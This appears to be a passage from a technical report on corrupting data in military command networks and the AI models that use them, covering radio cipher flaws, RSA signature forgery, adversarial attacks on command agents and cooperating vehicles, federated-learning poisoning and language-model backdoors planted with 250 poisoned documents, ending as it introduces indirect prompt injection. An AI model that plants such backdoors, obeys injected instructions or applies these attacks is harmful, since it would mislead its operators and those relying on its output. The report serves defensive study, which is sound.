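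An unlocked radio or tablet in enemy hands passes every cryptographic test. Ukraine reported in 2023 that Russian intelligence had tried to use captured tablets to plant malware. The harm a captured device can do depends largely on how soon its owners report the loss. If each device has its own key, administrators can revoke that key without changing the others, but if the whole network shares one key, they have to rekey all the remaining radios. They cannot safely send the new key encrypted under the old one, because the enemy has it.

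### The flaws in TETRA radios

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a digital radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) created in the 1990s. People in more than 100 countries use it, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025). Most users are in emergency services, transport and industry, but some are in armed forces.

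TETRA's basic encryption protects the radio link with one of four stream ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, all with 80-bit keys. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* explains that TEA2 was for European emergency services and TEA3 for those elsewhere, while TEA1 and TEA4 were for commercial use and restricted exports. ETSI kept all four secret. Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* reports that only radio makers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reverse-engineered the ciphers and found that nobody had published an in-depth security study of TETRA in more than twenty years.

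Midnight Blue published five flaws in the TETRA radio standard in 2023. The best known is in the TEA1 cipher, which shrinks its 80-bit key so much that consumer hardware can find it within minutes, as Candid.Technology reported. Trying every full 80-bit key at a billion guesses a second would take about 38 million years. The other critical flaw exposes text, voice and data on any TETRA network, whichever cipher it uses. TETRA radios derive the keystream partly from the network's time, which base stations broadcast without authentication, so an attacker can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse old keystream. A third flaw is that the radio link did not authenticate the ciphertext, the same weakness as in the textbook example.

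According to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, intelligence agencies and special forces are among the users who add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from one radio to another. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported that at least one version of this extra layer has a weakness like TEA1's, according to Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*. The weakness reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits. At a billion guesses a second, one machine could try every 56-bit key in a little over two years, and a thousand machines could do so in less than a day.

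The 2025 work covered six flaws, four of them critical. Several threaten integrity directly. The Stack reported that an attacker without the key can replay encrypted calls or inject speech into them. SC Media reported that encrypted short data messages can also be replayed, which matters more to battle-management software than speech does because TETRA radios can use these messages to send their positions. Another flaw affects networks that support several ciphers but use the same network key for all of them. An attacker who recovers the key through TEA1 can then read or forge traffic encrypted with a stronger cipher.

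In 2023, ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. It added that it had issued revised standards with new ciphers in October 2022 and knew of no attacks on working networks. It later decided to publish the ciphers. In response to the 2025 findings, ETSI said that the end-to-end layer is not part of its standard and that buyers can choose another.

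Software updates can fix the clock flaw, but TEA1 cannot be fixed, so its users have to switch to another cipher or rely on sound end-to-end encryption. For data traffic, the researchers recommend adding a separately authenticated connection on top of TETRA. Such changes can take years in a fleet of thousands of radios. The researchers showed that the flaws exist, but not that anyone has used them to feed false positions to a military AI.

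### What the attacks on 1024-bit RSA mean

RSA is a method for encryption and digital signatures that is secure only if very large numbers are hard to factor. Military radios mostly protect their traffic with ciphers in which both ends share a secret key, and advances in breaking RSA do not affect those ciphers. Signatures are more common on software updates and on the certificates that identify users and servers, where a forgery could let an attacker install software on a gateway or pose as a trusted server.

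In September 2026, researchers forged signatures for a 1024-bit RSA key without factoring it. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, describes how two Google DeepMind agents repeated the attack in under four days that November. The agents cut the computation for one forgery from 1,380 core-years (one processor core running for a year) to 391. Most of the gain came from faster code and better organisation, not new mathematics.

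The attacker first has to get the signing device to process about four billion pieces of data chosen by the attacker. That would take 46 days at a thousand a second, or about 127 years at one a second. The method does not apply if the device computes the hash (a short fingerprint of the message) itself, as a well-designed radio that signs its own reports would. The September team attacked a real hardware signing module, whereas DeepMind's agents used a software imitation and a test problem known in advance.

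An attacker can factor a signing key without access to the signer. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring a 1024-bit key would take about $30 million of computing. A government could afford that for a key that signs updates to an important system. The method in DeepMind's second result, which nobody has yet implemented, would start with a preparation stage that costs about as much as breaking one key, and would then make each additional key about 30 times cheaper to break. If both estimates are right, breaking ten keys would cost about $40 million instead of $300 million.

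*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) notes that the September method lowers the estimated security of these longer keys in some uses, but is practical only against 1024-bit keys. American standards already prohibit creating new signatures with 1024-bit keys, though they allow devices to check old ones. The main danger to a command network is therefore old equipment that still accepts 1024-bit signatures, and armed forces do not publish lists of such equipment.

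On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those systems must use such algorithms from 1 January 2027. That same week Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, without breaking either in practice. American officials said that the recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found further weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, again with no immediate danger to the public (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026).

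The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). The second warning is more serious for data corruption. Breaking a signature in 2035 cannot change a report that a commander used in 2026, but a radio still in service in 2035 would be open to forgery if nobody could replace its algorithm. Old recordings could still help an attacker indirectly, since they might reveal where radars are and how they report, details needed for a false data injection attack.

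### Permission after entry

Once an attacker has a valid account, the limits on that account matter more than the encryption. Under the principle of least privilege, each user, device and program has only the access its work requires. A radar's account could add reports under the radar's own name but not edit old ones, and a supply program could change ammunition records but not aircraft positions. An intruder who took over the radar could still submit false radar reports but could not record the nearest missile battery as out of ammunition.

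An AI tool that drafts plans needs read access to many data sources but seldom needs write access to most of them. If its account can only add recommendations to a separate table, an error or a hidden instruction cannot make it change the tracks that other programs use. Limiting each account to the access it needs, known as least privilege, takes constant work because people change jobs and units change tasks. In an emergency, administrators are tempted to give everyone access and restrict it later.

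Access logs record who read or changed each piece of data. They do not prevent a false entry, but they help investigators find the account responsible, the other records it accessed and the programs that copied them. The logs must be stored where an intruder cannot edit them, and a person or program must examine them. An Army memo in 2025 found that an early NGC2 prototype lacked basic controls over what users could see and do.

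Administrators can also separate networks, so that breaking into the payroll system does not give an intruder direct access to the air picture. Some separated networks are connected by a device that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. The device can export reports without letting commands back in, but it does not protect against false data travelling in the permitted direction. Separation also makes it harder to share data across networks, which is the purpose of a shared data layer.

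Zero trust is a security design that treats no part of the network as safe. An older network might check a user at the boundary and trust that user everywhere inside. Under zero trust, the system checks the user, the device and the data requested every time, and grants access only to that data for a limited period. The Pentagon is still introducing the design across its networks. Zero trust makes it harder for an intruder to move from one system to the next, but a captured radar that sends plausible reports in the usual way may pass every check.

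### How weak controls add up

To corrupt data unnoticed, an attacker has to get in, obtain the ability to write, and avoid detection. The chance of doing all three is

P(entry) × P(write access, given entry) × P(no detection, given writing)

The figures below are invented, but they show how moderate weaknesses multiply.

| Network | Entry | Write access | No detection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
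| Strong controls | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Weak controls | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
| Weak, but with strong entry controls | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Weak, but with strong write controls | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Weak, but with strong write controls and detection | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.012 |

Each step is at most four and a half times as likely in the weak network as in the strong one, but the whole attack is about 60 times as likely. In this example, better control over write access would help the owner more than better encryption at the entrance. That ranking depends on the figures, so an owner needs estimates for the actual network.

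Repeated attempts narrow the ratio between the weak and strong networks' chances of being compromised but widen the absolute gap. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 4% against strong controls and 94% against weak ones. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid as long as each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but these figures are hard to estimate. An intruder who steals an administrator's account, for example, gets in and obtains write access at the same time, and may be able to erase the logs as well.

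### The joint guidance on AI data

In May 2025 the American, British, Australian and New Zealand cyber security authorities published *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. Its intended readers include defence firms and owners of national security systems. It applies the protections above to stored data as well as to messages.

Much of the agencies' guidance concerns provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to them. They recommend a signed ledger that lets users add entries but not remove them. Whoever first supplies the data should sign them, and anyone who revises them should sign the revision. If someone converts a radar position to another map grid, the data store should keep the new version as a separate entry and document the change. Investigators could then trace a wrong position back to a gateway's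 conversion rule, which they might otherwise miss.

The guidance also recommends hashes to detect changes to data in storage or transit. A hash is useful only if the attacker cannot replace it along with the data, so signatures matter too. The agencies recommend AES-256 for encryption, and in 2025 they were already advising quantum-resistant methods for signatures. They also call for access controls based on the data's sensitivity, zero trust, regular risk assessments, and secure enclaves, which are protected areas where a computer can process data without exposing it to the computer's other software.

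These measures establish where data came from but not whether they are true. According to the guidance, content credentials, which are signed records attached to images and other media, help to assess authenticity but cannot by themselves settle whether the content is true. A false report from a captured radar would have a correct provenance record. Once the capture was discovered, the record would still help, because software could use it to find and withdraw everything that depended on that radar.

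### The price on slow and broken links

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations with reliable computers and networks. A battalion may have a radio link that carries 2,400 bits a second and fails for hours at a time. At that speed, a 40-byte position report takes 0.13 seconds to send. The table shows how much time different kinds of authentication add, excluding other overheads.

| Added to each report | Extra bytes | Extra time |
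|---|---|---|
| Shortened tag | 4 | 0.01 s |
| Full tag | 16 | 0.05 s |
| Typical elliptic-curve signature | 64 | 0.21 s |
| ML-DSA signature, at the size required for US national security systems | 4,627 | 15.4 s |

Authentication tags take up little capacity, so a unit that omits them saves little and loses the protection they give. Putting a quantum-resistant signature on every report would be impractical on this link, because a fast aircraft would travel almost 4 km while the signature was being sent. Two stations can instead use signatures once, to identify each other and agree on a key, and then rely on tags. On a broadcast net, however, the members would have to share a key, so a tag would again not show which of them sent a report. Reports can also be signed in batches. One signature for a hundred reports adds only about 46 bytes to each, but the receiver may have to wait for the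 whole batch before checking any of them.

Zero trust depends on a service that approves requests, which a unit may be unable to reach. A cut-off unit can keep using earlier approvals until they expire. If approvals last an hour, a jammer can lock the unit out of its own data by blocking the link for longer than that. If they last three days, a captured tablet may keep working for three days because the order to revoke its access cannot get through. Headquarters that lose contact with each other also cannot maintain a common ledger. Each has to extend its own copy, and someone has to reconcile the copies when the link returns.

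The designer must also decide what happens when a check fails. Under the joint guidance, a team should stop training and audit the database if it fails its certificate check. An air-defence crew cannot always stop. It should reject a report whose tag is wrong, but a report without proof of origin, perhaps from an ally with older radios, may be the only warning it gets.

Fusion software could accept such a report and assign it a large standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 3 km, the false report in the earlier example would move the estimate by only about 95 metres, but a true report from the ally would lose just as much influence.

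## Simulated attacks on command agents and on the messages between machines

Engineers cannot calculate in advance how much a false report will change the output of most learned models, as they can for a weighted average, so researchers attack the models in simulations and measure the damage. The experiments below leave out the break-in and assume the attacker can already change what a model receives. One uses a military scenario, and the others are civilian or laboratory work on simple games, drones and cars.

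### A command agent in StarCraft II

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues at Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory attacked an AI commander in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II (*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, 2023). They trained the commander by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Training took about 134,000 games with one standard method, PPO, and about 376,000 with another, A3C.

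The agent commands a Blue force against a Red force that follows a script. In the TigerClaw scenario, which Army experts wrote, Blue's armoured task force has to cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points and defeat the defenders. In the other scenario, NTC, Blue defends Fort Irwin in California. The agent earns 10 points for each Red unit it destroys and loses 10 for each Blue unit destroyed. In TigerClaw, it also gains 10 points when a unit crosses the riverbed and loses 10 when one retreats.

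At each step the agent receives a map image of 256 by 256 pixels showing the terrain and the units, and a list of 287 numbers with details such as each unit's type, health and position. It then orders one of five groups (aviation, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts or tanks) either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map.

The attacker changes both the image and the numbers before the agent receives them, using a method called the fast gradient sign method:

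x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the true observation and x′ is the altered one. The function f(x) gives the agent's preferences among its possible orders, and y is the order it prefers given x. The loss L is small when the agent strongly prefers y and grows as that preference weakens. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing each input number would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

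Such small changes can have a large effect because they all shift the agent's preference in the same direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent's preference for an order is a weighted sum of the 65,536 pixels, and that every weight has a size of 0.001. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction changes the sum by about 6.6, while moving each by 0.1 in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.026, because most of the changes cancel out.

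Dabholkar and colleagues ran 100 games at each of several values of ε. In most cases the median score fell steeply even at 0.05 and 0.08, and they judged 0.1 the best compromise between damage and stealth. In one TigerClaw game without an attack, Blue destroyed most of the Red force within 100 steps. Under attack, the agent often sent its units to areas with no enemy in them, and some units moved back and forth around one spot. Blue's aviation, which it needs in order to win, finished with 2% of its health on average, while Red's aviation kept 77%. In the defensive scenario, Blue retreated and largely avoided the fight. It lost only slightly more units than usual, but Red survived in much better condition.

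The attack failed against one agent, the A3C agent in TigerClaw, even when ε was above 0.1, but that agent played poorly to begin with. The team stopped training a PPO agent early so that it played about as badly, and it resisted the attack in much the same way. Both agents gave nearly the same orders whatever small changes the attacker made. An agent that responds less to the battlefield is harder to mislead, so resistance to attack is a useful measure only alongside performance when not under attack.

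Dabholkar and colleagues assume that the attacker can already intercept and change the agent's inputs, and has an exact copy of the agent from which to compute the gradient. They tested no defence, but they recommend work on detecting altered inputs and on training agents to withstand them.

Their attack also differs from anything an intruder on a radio link could do. Altering a position report moves one symbol on the map and leaves the other pixels unchanged. To shift every pixel by a chosen amount, the attacker would have to reach the data after the software has drawn the map, probably on the same computer as the agent. The 287 numbers look more like what a network carries, and small changes to those alone did only minor damage. But an intruder could also make large changes, such as reporting a tank battalion on the wrong side of the riverbed, and the experiment did not test how the agent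 would respond to that.

### Altered messages between cooperating machines

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies machines that work as a team to locate objects. Each machine runs the early stages of a neural network on its own sensor data and broadcasts the result, a large grid of numbers called a feature map. The receiver combines all the feature maps and runs the remaining stages. People cannot read these messages, so an operator would have little chance of noticing a false one.

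The team simulated drones viewing objects on a table and self-driving cars sharing laser scans. One machine in each group was hostile and could change each number in its message by at most 0.1. The results table lists the cars' average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses objects or reports false ones. The normal system averages the incoming messages at one stage, and a variant takes their median instead.

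| Cars, including one attacker | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, no attack | Median, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Random changes of the same size had no effect. Adding honest cars diluted the false message, and using the median helped further, though it lowered the score by two or three points in groups of four or six with no attacker. Attackers who planned together did more harm than the same number working separately. With two attackers among four cars, the score was 28.3 when they cooperated and 39.0 when they did not.

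The best defence was adversarial training, which means showing the model attacked messages while it learns. With four cars and one attacker, it raised the score from 52.3 to 90.0. But a model trained against one attacker scored only 75.3 against three, so the designer has to guess the number of attackers correctly or overestimate it.

The attacker did much worse without a copy of the victim's model. Attacks designed on a substitute model lowered the two-car score only from 82.2 to 81.3, because two networks that do the same job can represent it internally in different ways. When the attacker first intercepted genuine messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to 72.5. Encryption can therefore indirectly protect the integrity of messages, since an outsider who cannot read them will find it harder to design false ones.

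### A guarantee against a limited number of false messages

Adversarial training protects an agent only against attacks like those the agent was trained on. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain, as long as there are few enough of them. The agent learns to act on a small random selection of the messages it receives. In use, it works out an action for every possible selection of that size, then takes the most common action or, for quantities such as speed, the median.

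One test had nine agents, so each received eight messages. There are 28 ways to choose two messages from eight. If two of the eight are false, 15 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one false message. The honest pairs are in the majority, so the median action must lie within the range of actions they produce. With three false messages, only 10 of the 28 pairs contain only honest messages, and the guarantee no longer holds.

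Using single messages instead of pairs would restore the guarantee against three false messages out of eight, but the agent would act on less information each time. With N agents, some selection size gives the guarantee as long as fewer than (N − 1)/2 messages are false. When the agent chooses between separate actions, such as turning left or right, the winning action must also get more votes than the number of selections that contain a false message.

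Sun and colleagues tested the method in a food-collecting game and in a simulation of ten distributors managing stock. Agents using the method scored about as well with one or two false messages as with none, and with three they still did better than undefended agents. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages. Adversarial training, which had worked well for Tu and colleagues, did not help here, probably because Tu's attacker could make only small changes, while Sun's could replace a message with anything.

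The guarantee does not rule out dangerous results. If some honest messages suggest passing north of a minefield and others suggest passing south, a median route through the minefield is still within the guaranteed range. The method also needs most of the messages to be honest, and an intruder at a gateway that handles all of them can break that condition at once.

### False objects in a shared view of the road

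Research on self-driving cars has gone furthest in testing attacks by insiders. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who controls one of several cars that pool their sensor data, and who tries to make another car perceive a vehicle that is not there or miss one that is. Encryption and authentication do not prevent this, because the attacker falsifies the data before the car's software protects and sends it.

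The team simulated 300 scenes for each goal, with three to five cooperating cars in each. The attack's success rate depended on what the cars shared.

| Data shared | Adding a false vehicle | Hiding a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The success rates for adding vehicles are somewhat generous, because any overlap between the false vehicle and its intended place counted as a success. The bottom row most closely resembles a network of radars that exchange tracks. Adding a false object to a list is very easy, but hiding a real one almost never works if an honest participant sees and reports it.

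Zhang and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars on a test track and replayed it with the attacks added. In one replay, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu stopped for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle and the software reported a collision.

As a defence, each car broadcasts a simple map of the areas it sees as free or occupied, and the other cars check it for contradictions. Overall, this method detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Results for the four attacks on laser points and feature maps were between 81% and 84%, counted over all scenes, including those where the attack had failed. The check works only if at least one honest car can see the place in question.

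The same research group later got around such checks. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) slightly shifted the reported positions of real vehicles instead of adding or hiding vehicles. The 2023 check ignores contradictions smaller than about 2.7 square metres, and moving a four-metre car half a metre sideways creates one of only about two square metres. Existing defences, including MATE, detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. MATE had done well against invented objects in Hallyburton and Pajic's own simulations.

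A half-metre error matters because a tracker also uses position to estimate speed. If a car's reported position drifts half a metre sideways in half a second, the tracker infers a sideways speed of one metre per second. A three-second forecast then puts the car three metres over, almost a full lane. In simulated driving, false drift towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. False drift away from that lane, which concealed an approaching car, raised the risk of collision in 40%.

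A new defence that focuses on the objects most important for safety detected 58% to 84% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every frame at ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm about every two seconds, so a practical system would probably need several alarms in a row before acting.

These are civilian systems, and an air picture covers far greater distances with less accurate sensors. But military trackers also infer a target's course from successive positions. The result suggests that checks designed to catch invented aircraft may miss a gradual change in the course of a real one.

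### Choosing the victim and the moment

Imani and Lan, who argued that an adversary could time small falsehoods to do the most harm, also warn that a team can fail even when every member works correctly. For example, two drones may each have good reason to believe that the other is covering an area. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on timing, using tests in simple games. The three researchers work at the University of Adelaide and Australia's defence science organisation.

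In one game, up to 20 vehicles share what they see and decide at each step whether to stop or go through four junctions. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per game. The attacker altered messages to one vehicle at a time, in about half of the steps. Two of the attacks altered the messages by the same method and differed only in how they chose which vehicle to attack and when. One changed every decision it targeted, but collisions rose only to 0.16 per game. The other picked moments when the vehicle's best option was much better than its worst, and caused 15.2 collisions per game. The share of targeted decisions that an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

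Teams that used a learned code of four possible messages were much harder to disrupt, with at most 0.51 collisions per game in the same setting. The rules of the test partly explain this result. The attacker could change a message only by a distance of one, while valid messages lie at least two apart, so it could never turn one valid message into another. A receiver that rejected invalid messages would have stopped every attack of this kind, but a real intruder might send a message that is valid but wrong.

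Some attacks improved the teams' results, which Standen and colleagues take as a sign that their agents had not learned to play as well as the researchers had assumed. The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the agents, so the figures are close to the worst case.

### Why RAND rates the risk lower

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied the practical difficulties an attacker faces. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a scenario in which American forces use AI to analyse camera images, imaging radar and intercepted communications in search of a valuable asset that the enemy wants to keep hidden. The paper concludes that attacks of this type pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

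The first test measured how much an attacker needs to know, using a small model that sorts thumbnail pictures into ten categories. The model's accuracy was 73% without an attack. An attacker with an exact copy of the model reduced this to 8%, and one who had neither the training data nor the model's design, and so built a substitute, reduced it to 18%. The attacker's lack of knowledge therefore gave the model very little protection in this test, although the substitute was probably a close match because the pictures were so uniform.

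The attack was much harder to carry out through a real sensor. The RAND team computed patterns intended to stop AI from recognising vehicles, printed them, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Patterns added digitally to test images had reduced detection to almost zero, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer pick up the details. To work at the distances at which military aircraft operate, the patterns might have to be the size of football fields.

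They also calculate that if a pattern fooled the AI in 99% of video frames, the AI would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that each frame is independent. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the real gaps between detections would probably be longer.

Simpler methods often worked as well or better. In simulated radar images, metal reflectors on vehicles cut the detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining the model brought it back to 56. In voice recordings, a carefully computed disturbance reduced speaker identification accuracy from 82% to 70%, while lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The disturbance's inventors had designed it to fool transcription, so the comparison is a little unfair.

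Using several types of sensor helps because a painted pattern that fools a camera does not fool a radar. But Zhang and colleagues at RAND warn against settling disagreements between sensors by a simple majority vote. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly. They recommend software that keeps a history of each object and compares new detections with that history.

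### Whether network access answers RAND's objection

RAND's low rating applies to attacks the enemy carries out physically, in front of the sensor. The team left out digital delivery, in which an intruder changes the data on its way to the AI, because it would first require a cyberattack. Such an intruder does not have to worry about the drone's height or camera angle. That can make a large difference, as the near-zero detection rates in RAND's digital tests show.

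How much protection several types of sensor provide depends on what the intruder can access. Someone who controls a drone's video link can remove a vehicle from the video, but the radar will still detect it. Someone who can write to a shared data store may be able to alter the camera, radar and communications records together, in which case combining them gives no independent check.

An attacker with access to the network may still not know the model. RAND's test with thumbnails suggests that an attacker can use a rough substitute for it, while Tu and colleagues found substitutes almost useless until the attacker had intercepted genuine messages. A captured vehicle or tablet could provide both network access and the model if it holds valid keys and a copy of the model. Both studies of cooperating cars assume something similar. A model that runs only on a server at headquarters is harder to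 copy.

One of RAND's arguments is stronger when the attacker is already inside the network. An intruder who can alter an image before the AI examines it may also be able to delete the resulting track or change its identity from hostile to friendly. This doesn't require gradients or a copy of the model, and it also misleads older software and human officers. Computing adversarial changes to the data is worth the extra work mainly when someone would notice a cruder change, for instance because an officer is looking at the same image or the software compares several sensors. The half-metre shifts in the 2026 car study are the best example so far of such computed changes.

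RAND also points out that an intruder could do something more destructive, such as disabling the system. That would be easier than creating a false picture, but the victims would notice it sooner.

Network access therefore removes RAND's main practical objection to adversarial attacks, but it also makes many of them unnecessary. In Sun and colleagues' games, undefended agents performed much worse even when the false messages were randomly generated. A defence that looks only for the fine patterns typical of adversarial attacks would not protect a command network from an intruder who simply enters the wrong coordinates.

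## Experiments on models that learn from network data or read messages

The simulated attacks in StarCraft II and on cooperating cars did harm only while the attacker was changing what the models received. The models themselves were not altered and would work as before once they received correct data. A false record does longer-lasting harm if engineers later train a model on it, because the training changes the model. Hostile text can also do harm after the intruder has disconnected, since it may sit in a message store until a language model reads it.

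### Retraining on false records

Armed forces have to retrain their models as the enemy's equipment and tactics change. Engineers collect recent tracks, label them and train a new version. An intruder who alters those records therefore changes the next model without needing access to it.

In an invented example, a classifier labels aircraft by speed alone, with its dividing line halfway between the average speeds of friendly and hostile aircraft in its records. A hundred friendly records average 200 metres per second and the hostile records average 300, so the line is at 250. An intruder adds 25 false records of friendly aircraft flying at 400. The friendly average rises to (100 × 200 + 25 × 400)/125 = 240, and retraining moves the line to 270. Hostile aircraft flying at 260 now pass as friendly, although the intruder neither added nor changed any records at that speed.

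The system can also reinforce the error if it adds its own labels to the training data. Suppose it labels 50 hostile aircraft flying at 260 as friendly before somebody finds and deletes the 25 false records. Retraining on the remaining records gives a friendly average of 220 and a line at 260, which is still too high. The NSA and its partner agencies advise owners to verify a model again whenever it takes in new data or user feedback, and to protect those data as strictly as the original training data.

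In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps thesis, Strom (2021) argued that troops must learn to deceive autonomous weapons, because gunfire cannot suppress machines that feel no fear. Strom tested poisoning and evasion as ways to do this, using simple classifiers and simulated data.

### One captured unit in federated learning

Units with poor links may be unable to send all their recordings to a central server. In federated learning, each unit trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the changes to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The server averages the changes and sends the result to everyone:

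w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

Here w is the current value of one weight and w′ is its new value. Δₖ is the change that unit k proposes, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples for all units.

Suppose ten units have equal amounts of data. Nine honest units propose changes to one weight of 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, which add up to 0.9. The enemy has captured the tenth and wants the weight to fall by 1, so it sends 10 × (−1) − 0.9 = −10.9, and the average becomes (0.9 − 10.9)/10 = −1. An attacker who does not know the other changes can send −10, which lowers the weight by 0.91. By scaling its changes to all the weights this way, one unit in ten can replace the shared model with something close to its own.

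The attacker can get nearly the same result by lying about nₖ. If each honest unit reports 1,000 examples and the captured one claims 91,000, the captured unit's change counts for 91% of the average. It can then send an ordinary change of −1 and still move the weight by −0.90. The server should not let a unit decide how much its own change counts, just as a sensor fusion system should not let a source do so by reporting a false accuracy figure.

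The usual defences limit the size of each change or replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values. The table shows their effect on the captured unit's −10.9 and on a case with no attacker, in which one unit has learned something new and proposes 1 while the other nine propose 0.

| Rule | Captured unit sends −10.9 | One honest unit proposes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.000 | 0.100 |
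| Limit every change to 0.2 either way, then average | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| Drop the highest and lowest, then average | 0.095 | 0 |
| Median | 0.095 | 0 |

All three defences stop the attack, but they also suppress the honest discovery. If only one unit has met a new enemy jammer, the median discards everything that unit learned. Units on different parts of a front will often have very different data, so a server that rejects outliers may reject the most useful reports.

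An attacker can also keep its changes within the range of the honest units' changes. Honest units will partly correct a small error when they next train, because their own data contradict it. They cannot correct the model's response to an input that never occurs in their data, and an attacker can choose such an input. The median also works only if most units are honest, as in sensor fusion.

Privacy protection can also interfere with these defences. The NSA guidance recommends secure multi-party computation for decentralised training, which lets participants compute a joint result without revealing their contributions. If the server receives only the sum of the changes, it cannot take a median or detect the −10.9. The designers would have to add a cryptographic proof that each hidden change is within the limit.

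### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs to plant one stays nearly the same across the model sizes tested. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

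Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

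The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) so that the trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning is the more relevant case for a force that buys a commercial model and adapts it with its own records.

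The number 250 does not apply directly to military models, because the study tested language models, and a classifier of radar tracks learns from different data in a different way. Gibberish is also a crude effect that any user would notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether subtler behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in particular circumstances, needs more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. An attacker must also get the documents into the training set, and later get the trigger into the model's input. The study does show, however, that a large volume of clean data cannot be relied on for protection.

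### Instructions hidden in messages

Unlike poisoning, prompt injection does not require the owner to train a model on false data. A language model receives its operator's request and the material it has to work on as one stream of text. Training teaches it to obey the request and only read the material, but no fixed rule inside the model enforces the difference. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in the material, and the model follows it.

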